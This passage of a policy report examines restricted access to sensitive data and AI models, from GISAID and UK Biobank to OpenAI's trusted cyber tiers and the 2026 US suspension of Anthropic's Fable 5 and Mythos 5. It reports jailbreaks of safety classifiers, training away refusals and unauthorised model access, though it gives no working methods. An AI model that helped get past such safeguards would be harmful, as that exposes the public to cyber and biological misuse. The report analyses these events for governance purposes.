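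A second dispute concerned data feeds. Ordinary users log in and download sequences by hand, which is impractical for a website that tracks the whole pandemic. During the pandemic, GISAID gave some groups bulk files under extra agreements, in effect a more privileged tier. One was Nextstrain, an open-source project that publishes family trees of viruses. On 1 October 2025, GISAID told Nextstrain that updates to its feed would stop immediately, according to their published exchange (Nextstrain, 2025).

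Nextstrain asked for a simple file to keep its global tree up to date. GISAID refused, calling the regular transfer of large files "not sustainable and a waste of resources", according to Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025). Nextstrain replied that one file could serve several analysis websites, and that splitting it by year would mean it took fewer resources to produce.

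By January 2026 GISAID was giving a different reason for ending data feeds. *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) reports that audits had found people breaking their agreements, and that GISAID had ended the feeds of some who had seriously encroached on contributors' rights. GISAID also published letters with the names removed. In one, *Individual Four redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), it told the recipient that the feed was only for updating a particular software package, and accused them of republishing data. In the same letter, GISAID said it was ending the feed partly because hardly anyone was downloading it.

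GISAID stressed that the affected users kept their regular accounts. Nextstrain's *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026), also signed by members of three other projects, accused GISAID of rewriting history and cited emails from 2020. Cost and misuse could both have contributed to GISAID's decision to cut the feed, but GISAID would have been more convincing if it had raised the misuse with Nextstrain at the time.

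No government ordered these suspensions. GISAID described the feed cut-offs as a response to misconduct, while the users described them as arbitrary. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right because GISAID chose the auditors and published only part of the evidence. Keeping individual accounts open reduced the disruption for the scientists but did not help the health officials and members of the public who relied on the websites, since most of them had never had an account.

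### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data from about 500,000 British volunteers. More than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries use it, according to Help Net Security's *500,000 UK volunteers' medical data listed for sale on Alibaba* (2026). From 2012 it let approved researchers download records with names and other identifying details removed. They signed an agreement to delete their copies at the end of the project. In 2020 it introduced an online research platform for large genome files, and in 2024 it required nearly everyone to use the platform to access the data.

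On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned the charity UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, according to a report by its Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer individual records, and at least one of these covered all 500,000 participants.

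UK Biobank traced the records to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, the project's leader said that a postgraduate not registered on it had used a colleague's login. In another, the explanation was that a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify either explanation. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

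The case gives some support to NIH's decision a year earlier to exclude Chinese institutions. But researchers in other countries also borrow colleagues' passwords. Help Net Security also notes earlier leaks, reported by the Guardian, in which researchers accidentally put participants' data on public pages of the code-sharing site GitHub. The vetting failed because UK Biobank had checked the registered researchers but could not tell who was using their accounts.

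Researchers have to be able to take their results off the platform, but UK Biobank had no system to check whether a file of results also contained participants' records. It was already buying an automated one, which it expected to have in early 2027.

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April and closed the platform to everyone on 22 April, which interrupted analyses in progress. The next day, technology minister Ian Murray said in his *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) that the government had asked UK Biobank to pause access until it could prevent such downloads. The Oversight Committee's report confirms this in one passage, but says in another that UK Biobank suggested the shutdown and the government agreed.

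Either way, it was not a legal order. UK Biobank is independent of the government, but it could not easily refuse because it depends on public bodies for participants' health records and part of its funding. It suspended access for everyone. The hospitals behind the leak were banned, and thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong lost access too.

Rory Collins, the chief executive, initially described a temporary halt while the charity limited the size of the files researchers could download. Later, in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, he acknowledged "serious consequences for researchers" and promised not to charge them for storage or interrupted jobs during the closure. In another message, *UKB-RAP* (2026), he extended every project by six months and announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to analyse data but not download results. A manual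 check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027.

This plan suggests that a selective suspension could have worked in April if UK Biobank had been able to block downloads reliably. It could have blocked them that afternoon and let people continue their analyses. Without the checking system, it could only leave the leak open or close the whole platform.

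The UK Biobank research platform had not reopened by the end of September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for a researcher to return. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the government bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with it. The researcher's institution also had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of data from finished projects. The charity also stopped accepting new project applications and hoped to resume in late 2026.

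In the autumn, SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reported that the experts had given their approval but the charity was still waiting for the government bodies. Some researchers would stay barred because they had not removed participants' data from their code repositories. On 13 November, nearly seven months after the closure, the Chinese business magazine Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) still described the phased reopening as a plan. UK Biobank intended to vet the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions more thoroughly. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited local researchers to a session on 16 December about the new platform and what they could export from it.

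For most of 2026, UK Biobank treated every researcher as a risk because it had no other way to stop the few who were. The Oversight Committee's plans avoid doing so. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientists' comments to journalists, praised UK Biobank for this and thought the committee had balanced security and research well.

The closure also did nothing about copies downloaded under the old rules. The committee recommended making researchers confirm that they had deleted data from finished projects, auditing some of them, and encouraging projects that still used downloaded data to move to the platform. Presumably those projects could continue during the closure. If so, the closure cut off researchers who had moved to the safer platform but not those still using the riskier downloads.

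### Grading biological data before AI training

AI models trained on restricted records create a problem similar to that of copies, because they can sometimes reproduce parts of those records, and anyone with a model's weights can keep trying to extract them. NIH has restricted the use of its controlled-access data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee recommended research into how easily someone could identify participants in supposedly anonymous data, and wanted it to account for the next generation of AI models.

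In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a single controlled-access policy for all its institutes. The policy would list the types of human data that must always be controlled and set criteria for other types. At present, whether data are controlled can depend on which policy a study falls under. With a common list, AI developers would know in advance which data they could use freely, though the list's main purpose is to protect the people who supplied the data.

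In early 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed grading pathogen data too, by how much the data would help an AI model design something dangerous. Their "biosecurity data levels" are modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to results that connect particular changes in a virus to dangerous properties, such as spreading more easily between people. Some developers of biological AI models already leave viruses that infect humans out of their training data, but each developer decides for itself.

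Much of the relevant data is already public, with copies of virus genomes on servers all over the world, so grading could restrict only new data. Controls on old genome sequences would therefore mostly inconvenience honest users. Grading could also fail after training, because someone with a model's weights can train it further on the data its developer left out. Neither problem rules out grading, since experiments that measure what a mutation does are expensive and their future results are not yet available to download.

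Data are also hard to grade before anyone knows what a model will learn from them. Officials would need a narrower definition than the one that caught tuberculosis research in 2025. A definition limited to measured increases in how well a virus spreads or evades immunity would cover less by mistake, but it would still include some of the data that surveillance teams and vaccine makers need most urgently in an outbreak. Even the several weeks that a dbGaP committee typically takes to review a request would then be too long.

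## How AI developers built restricted release, 2019 to spring 2026

AI developers have relied more on restricting who can use a finished model than on leaving dangerous data out of training to limit what it can do. They began restricting access when language models could do little more than continue a paragraph.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2. A user typed the start of a text and the model continued it, often plausibly. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI at first published only the smallest, with 124 million, because it worried that people would use the full model to write spam and fake news or to impersonate others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a policy it called staged release.

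OpenAI wanted time to look for misuse and to let others prepare for it. It gave the larger versions to a few research groups under legal agreements, which made them a small vetted tier. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 on extremist writings and showed that it could produce new propaganda in the same style. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that the model had generated. Stories from the full version averaged 6.91 out of 10 and those from the next largest averaged 6.72, so withholding only the last version achieved little. In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

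Two recent graduates of Brown University had by then trained their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 of cloud computing, and put it online in August. For the last few months of the staged release, anyone could download a rough equivalent of the model that OpenAI was still holding back. Staged release also can't undo a stage that has already happened, so if OpenAI had found serious misuse after the August version came out, it could have cancelled the November version but not taken back the August one.

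OpenAI did not publish the weights of the next model, GPT-3, at all. From June 2020 it ran the model on its own servers and let customers send text to it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. Customers joined a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed what they had built before they could offer it to the public. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021. OpenAI hosted GPT-3 partly to prevent misuse, but also to earn income and because few customers could have afforded the hardware to run such a large model. It is hard to say how much the fear of misuse mattered, since the other reasons would have justified hosting without it.

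Hosting let OpenAI withdraw a user's access, which it could not do with GPT-2. In 2021 it told Jason Rohrer, a game designer, to add filters and monitoring to Project December, his website where people could build chatbots that imitated particular people, including dead relatives. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI cut off his access.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and industrial laboratories could apply to download the weights, and Meta vetted the applicants. The licence forbade commercial use. About a week later someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

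Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. Within days of the leak, a programmer published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.

Every copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and a user with some skill can train away the refusals the developer built in. Even if Meta had identified and sued the person who leaked LLaMA, it might not have recovered a single copy. The vetted researchers kept their access throughout, but the leak also gave access to the users Meta had excluded.

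A developer that hosts its model can cut people off later, as long as it protects its own copy of the weights. Anyone who stole them could keep using the model, like someone who downloaded LLaMA. But guarding one company's servers is easier than relying on every approved researcher to keep a file private.

### Structured access, identity checks and a head start for defenders

Shevlane's theory of structured access, published the year before the leak, explains why Meta's approach was fragile. Structured access aims to stop people from using a system harmfully and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. Meta's licence addressed the first aim on paper, but Meta gave up on the second when it handed over the weights.

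Structured access has drawbacks even when it works. Outside researchers often need to examine a model's weights to find out why it behaves as it does, and an ordinary API does not let them. The developer also decides who may use the model and for what, and many people would rather not leave that decision to a company with commercial interests.

Hosting also does little good if the host does not know its customers. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two policy researchers, proposed that cloud companies run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train an advanced model. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in January 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted its more advanced models to verify themselves with a government-issued ID. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025)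 that this was simpler than Microsoft's system but less suited to large companies, because it verified the organisation and not each user. One employee could therefore verify a company without OpenAI knowing who the company's other users were.

Identity checks can exclude some people, but they don't determine who should get more access than the public. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes three approaches to access for cyber security, which grow stricter as a capability becomes more dangerous. Developers would promote wide access to the safest tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone by default, with exceptions for selected defenders.

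The argument for giving defenders a head start is that after finding a flaw they must write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. If the maker of an operating system gets a powerful model three months early, it can protect customers who never had access to the model. But a small hospital with old equipment may not install the patch for years. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the software maker's head start can leave the hospital worse off for a while.

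### Managed access to biological AI tools

Developers of AI tools that predict or design proteins and genomes have tried similar restrictions, which biosecurity specialists call managed access. In May 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them, but did not publish its code. Scientists could use the tool for non-commercial work through a free website, which limited daily use and the choice of molecules. More than a thousand people signed a letter complaining that they could not properly check or build on the research. In November DeepMind published the code and let academics apply for the model's weights.

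DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3 partly for biosecurity and partly because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. By the end of 2024, other groups were releasing their own versions, some with no restrictions on use.

EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, published the weights of a small version of its protein model ESM3. It trained that version without data on viruses and toxins, and offered the larger versions as a hosted service.

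Managed access is harder to maintain for biological tools than for the largest language models. Many of the tools are cheap enough for a university group to reproduce, and academics usually want to publish their code. A university laboratory is also unlikely to have staff who can check every applicant. But someone who misuses a design tool still has to make what it designs in a laboratory, where other controls may apply.

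### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government took a more centralised approach in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. Companies in the United States and eighteen allies could obtain the chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could expect refusal. Most countries were in the middle tier, which limited how much computing power each could import. Data-centre operators in these countries could import more chips if they met security requirements and BIS approved them in advance.

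The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, under the code 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had passed at the time. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, though an exception covered many transfers to firms from allied countries. Weights that the developer had already published were exempt. BIS had evidently concluded from LLaMA, as others had, that export law can control a file only while few people have it.

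The rule was flawed as a vetted tier because a trustworthy hospital in Poland, a middle-tier country, faced more restrictions than an unknown company in Spain, a top-tier one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had objected to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

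BIS promised a replacement but left the text of the old rule in place, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered. BIS rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. The government therefore still had an unenforced control designed for advanced AI models in its regulations when it ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

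The November rule still used country lists. Morrison Foerster reports that it required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers. Exporters also needed a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Data centres already doing this had 90 days to get a licence, which is much more lenient than an "is informed" letter.

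### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

By early 2026 the most urgent question was who should use models that could find and exploit flaws in software. On 5 February OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The same request could come from someone repairing the code or someone planning to break into it. A filter that checks only the request must block both users or allow both, so information about the user is useful.

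For ordinary users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran classifiers, which are smaller programs that look for suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the classifiers sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. This arrangement resembled the export browsers of the 1990s, which dropped to weaker encryption on websites without a special certificate. But OpenAI's models ran on its own servers, so users had no stronger code on their computers for a program like Fortify to unlock.

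Individuals could join by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The identity check used a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). An organisation had to describe its intended use and attest that its answers were true, and OpenAI checked basic facts about the business.

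On 14 April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added a stricter tier for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the model could also help to analyse software without its source code, which is useful for studying malware. OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". However, OpenAI still vetted the vendors, organisations and researchers that received the most permissive tier. It also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

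By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a published flaw in web software. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploited the flaw and offered to help find affected systems instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit so that a defender could check whether a repair had worked, but it would not test the exploit on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a limited group that included defenders of critical infrastructure, wrote a program to attack the live system and tried it on a vulnerable test service.

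OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and it was not expected to be much better at hacking. The tiers therefore differed in which requests the model would carry out. The request in OpenAI's example named a target but included no evidence that the user had permission to attack it, which an identity check would not establish. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

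Even trusted users could not use the models to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its permissive models for customers with zero data retention, which means it keeps no record of their requests. It was particularly concerned about customers using the models through another company's platform, where it had less information about who they were and what they were doing. Such limits would be a problem for defenders, because a bank looking for security flaws in its own systems has good reason not to want another company to keep the results.

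OpenAI's terms for organisations tied access to particular user accounts and keys, which members could not share with outsiders. Members had to report any suspected misuse at once, and OpenAI could suspend them "in its sole discretion" without a refund. From June, the most privileged individual users also had to protect their accounts against phishing. From September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored in a physical device. Those who did not set one up would return to ordinary access. A passkey makes it much harder to steal an account remotely. Such a rule might have helped UK Biobank, where people borrowed logins, although a user can still lend the device to someone else.

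On 11 May OpenAI announced Daybreak, which combined the three levels with Codex Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws and proposes repairs. Daybreak builds on the existing trusted access programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* lists Cloudflare, Cisco, Oracle and Akamai among the first partners. Daybreak added no new kind of vetting in May, but OpenAI reorganised its tiers in August, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

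### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted its model more tightly. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that over the previous few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a computer. These are the developer's own claims, but maintainers had patched the flaws in both examples by the time of the announcement.

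Anthropic called its vetted tier Project Glasswing. It included eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to carry out authorised test attacks. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

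Most of these partners were organisations whose software millions of people depended on, much like the privileged group in *Asymmetry by Design*. This was a sensible way to choose a small group, and well-known companies are fairly easy to identify. But Anthropic did not explain in its launch announcement what it had checked about each partner or its employees. Independent security researchers had no general way to apply, although maintainers of open-source software could request access through another programme.

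Anthropic monitored how partners used the model. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of part of the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), describes classifiers that looked for three categories of cyber activity, one of them prohibited use. The same website's *Project Glasswing* page indicates that the classifiers did not block vetted partners' requests. This makes sense for people whose job is to write exploits, because a filter would constantly interrupt them, but it also means that Anthropic would probably learn about misuse only after the model had answered.

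By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released publicly that month, automatically blocked requests that suggested high-risk or prohibited cyber uses. Anthropic had also experimented during training with making the model worse at such work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the company wanted to test its safeguards on a less capable model before widely releasing one like Mythos. Security professionals whose legitimate work the filters blocked could apply to a free Cyber Verification Program, but they had to let Anthropic retain their data. OpenAI had shown a similar preference for retaining data.

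On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day it was announced. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It had not yet confirmed a breach. Bloomberg described people using the hosted model and did not suggest that they had obtained its weights. If the report was right, Anthropic could stop them by closing off their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But it would also mean that outsiders had used the model for two weeks because of a weakness at a supplier, even though Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully.

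### The government's role by early June

Neither company needed government permission to choose its users, but both were consulting officials. The federal government's position was confused. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in the spring, but by May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The White House was also considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models.

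Anthropic meanwhile expanded Project Glasswing, announcing about 150 more members on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare organisations. It said they would have to meet its security requirements, which it did not list, before they could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on a partner's software could in most cases affect more than 100 million people.

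The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, and Anthropic said the slowest part of the work was now checking, reporting and repairing them. This weakened the case for adding more people to look for flaws, at least until repairs caught up. It also made continuous access more important, because many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release. A partner that lost the model halfway through would be slower to repair the flaws it already knew about.

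The announcements of the two programmes covered keeping the wrong people out in some detail, but not how members would continue their work if a government ordered the model offline. The new Glasswing members were based in more than fifteen countries, so many of the people using the model were bound to be foreign nationals, the group that the export-control directive of 12 June would cover.

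## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week after expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, one for the public and one for vetted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreigners' access to both. Anthropic switched them off for everyone that evening, and the public version stayed off for about eighteen days.

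### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 also lacked strict safeguards against biological misuse, according to *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

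In April, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The new release gave the public a model of the same class, with only safeguards keeping ordinary subscribers from the capabilities available to partners. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

One of the most important safeguards was a set of classifiers that monitored each conversation. They blocked clearly dangerous requests, such as those to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as those to search for security flaws. They also blocked a "safety margin", Anthropic's term for requests that were probably harmless but might not be. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained about refusals.

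The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, a technique that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works on only a few kinds of request and may get no further than the margin, where the answers are very unlikely to do harm. A universal one would allow a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate them.

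### From Amazon's call to the return of Fable 5

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

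On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., a source at the company told Axios, the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a national security threat, which officials did not describe. Anthropic left the models up, and the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. (Some later accounts treat the 90 minutes as the time the directive allowed, but in Axios' chronology that deadline came hours earlier.)

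The directive was an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, though he cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use.

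Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. On Sunday more than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Anthropic and the government then talked daily for two weeks.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He named these users in an annex to his letter and said nothing about Fable 5. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June.

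| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 (public) | Mythos 5 (vetted) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On, worldwide | On for a small group of partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Off | Returning to more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Off, but no licence needed | No licence needed |
| 1 July | On, worldwide | On for approved US organisations, others waiting |

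On 1 July ordinary users outside the United States could use Fable 5 again, but Glasswing partners abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5. Lutnick had removed the licence requirement for every user of both models, so the law no longer barred these partners. Anthropic nevertheless said it was coordinating with the government before extending Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners. As a result, some of the users it had vetted were among the last to regain access.

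### Why a nationality order stopped everyone

Export law distinguishes US persons from foreign persons, but Anthropic did not know which of its users were which. It could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but foreign students and workers inside the country would have kept their access, as would anyone abroad who connected through an American address. Checking passports would not have settled the question either, because lawful residents do not count as foreign persons, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

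Anthropic gave two reasons for closing the models to everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An example with invented numbers shows how hard the second problem is. Suppose Fable 5 had 6 million foreign users and Anthropic had a check that gave the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. The check would wrongly admit one foreign user in a thousand:

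6,000,000 × 0.001 = 6,000

Admitting any one of those 6,000 people could count as an unlicensed export. A check that was right 99.99 percent of the time would still admit 600. To expect fewer than one mistake, Anthropic would need a check that failed less than once in 6 million attempts, and no identity check on a consumer website is likely to be that good. The real number of users may have been much higher, since Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

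This assumes the government would have treated every mistake as a violation. It could instead have told Anthropic what standard of checking it would accept and allowed a week to set that up. Afterwards the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality.

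The lack of a nationality check explains the first night of the suspension better than the next two weeks. OpenAI was already checking government-issued IDs for its cyber programme, so Anthropic could perhaps have reopened Fable 5 to users who proved they were American. But the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who would have had to stop working on the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

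The US government had imposed a much narrower suspension in March 2025. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs a portal where approved users can see commercial satellite images the government has bought. After President Trump paused intelligence support for Ukraine, the agency suspended the country's access, as a spokesperson confirmed in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). According to Arab News, Maxar, which supplies some of the images, said that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts and that Maxar's other customer programmes had not changed.

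Ukrainian forces lost access to the satellite images on 6 March, a military source told Seyler (2025) of ABC News. Users received notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*. Users cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* said access was back by 12 March.

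Six days is a long time for a country under attack to go without images, and Ukraine had not broken the portal's rules. But the agency could exclude Ukraine without closing the portal to everyone else. Presumably the portal's operators already knew which accounts were Ukrainian and could switch them off. Anthropic would have had to find out each Fable 5 user's nationality before it could do the same.

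### The vetted partners and Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing had more in common with the imagery portal than with Fable 5, because Anthropic had chosen every member. But the members were organisations and the order applied to individuals, and an American bank may employ engineers in India and visa holders in New York. The ban covered foreign employees of US companies as well as cyber defenders at international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

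Glasswing's members could have told Anthropic which of their employees were US persons, since American employers have to check that their hires may work in the country. Collecting this information from a few hundred organisations might have taken several days. Anthropic could therefore have suspended Mythos 5 selectively, though probably not on the evening of 12 June.

The government's reason for including Mythos 5 in the order is less clear. The reported jailbreak let users of Fable 5 do a little of what the vetted partners already had permission to do. If weak safeguards were the only concern, the government could have suspended Fable 5, the public version, and let the partners keep using Mythos 5.

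The White House may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. According to a single unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. The source did not explain how the White House knew or which group it was. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this when discussing the jailbreak and the order, and that it prohibits use of its products from within China. Semafor later described US concern about a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Concern about one partner would be a reason to remove that partner, but it is weak grounds for excluding every foreigner in the programme.

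Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout the suspension. Members were at first unsure whether the order, which named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also covered the Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed that they still had access, according to Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg. CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, had received full access to the Preview shortly before the order, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

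The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did worse. Anthropic had invited it to join Glasswing before the order, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported, but afterwards told it that it would no longer get access. If the order did not cover Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no clear legal duty to refuse ENISA. It may have thought it unwise to give a foreign agency a closely related model while negotiating with Washington. Anthropic did not explain how it decided which members could use the Preview, and two American companies and one European agency are too few cases to establish a rule.

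Continued access to Mythos Preview was useful to defenders, but its omission from the order casts doubt on how carefully the government drafted it. In April Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous for general release, so an order about dangerous capabilities should have covered it or explained why not. Members kept access because the order did not name Mythos Preview, and Lutnick could have added it the next day.

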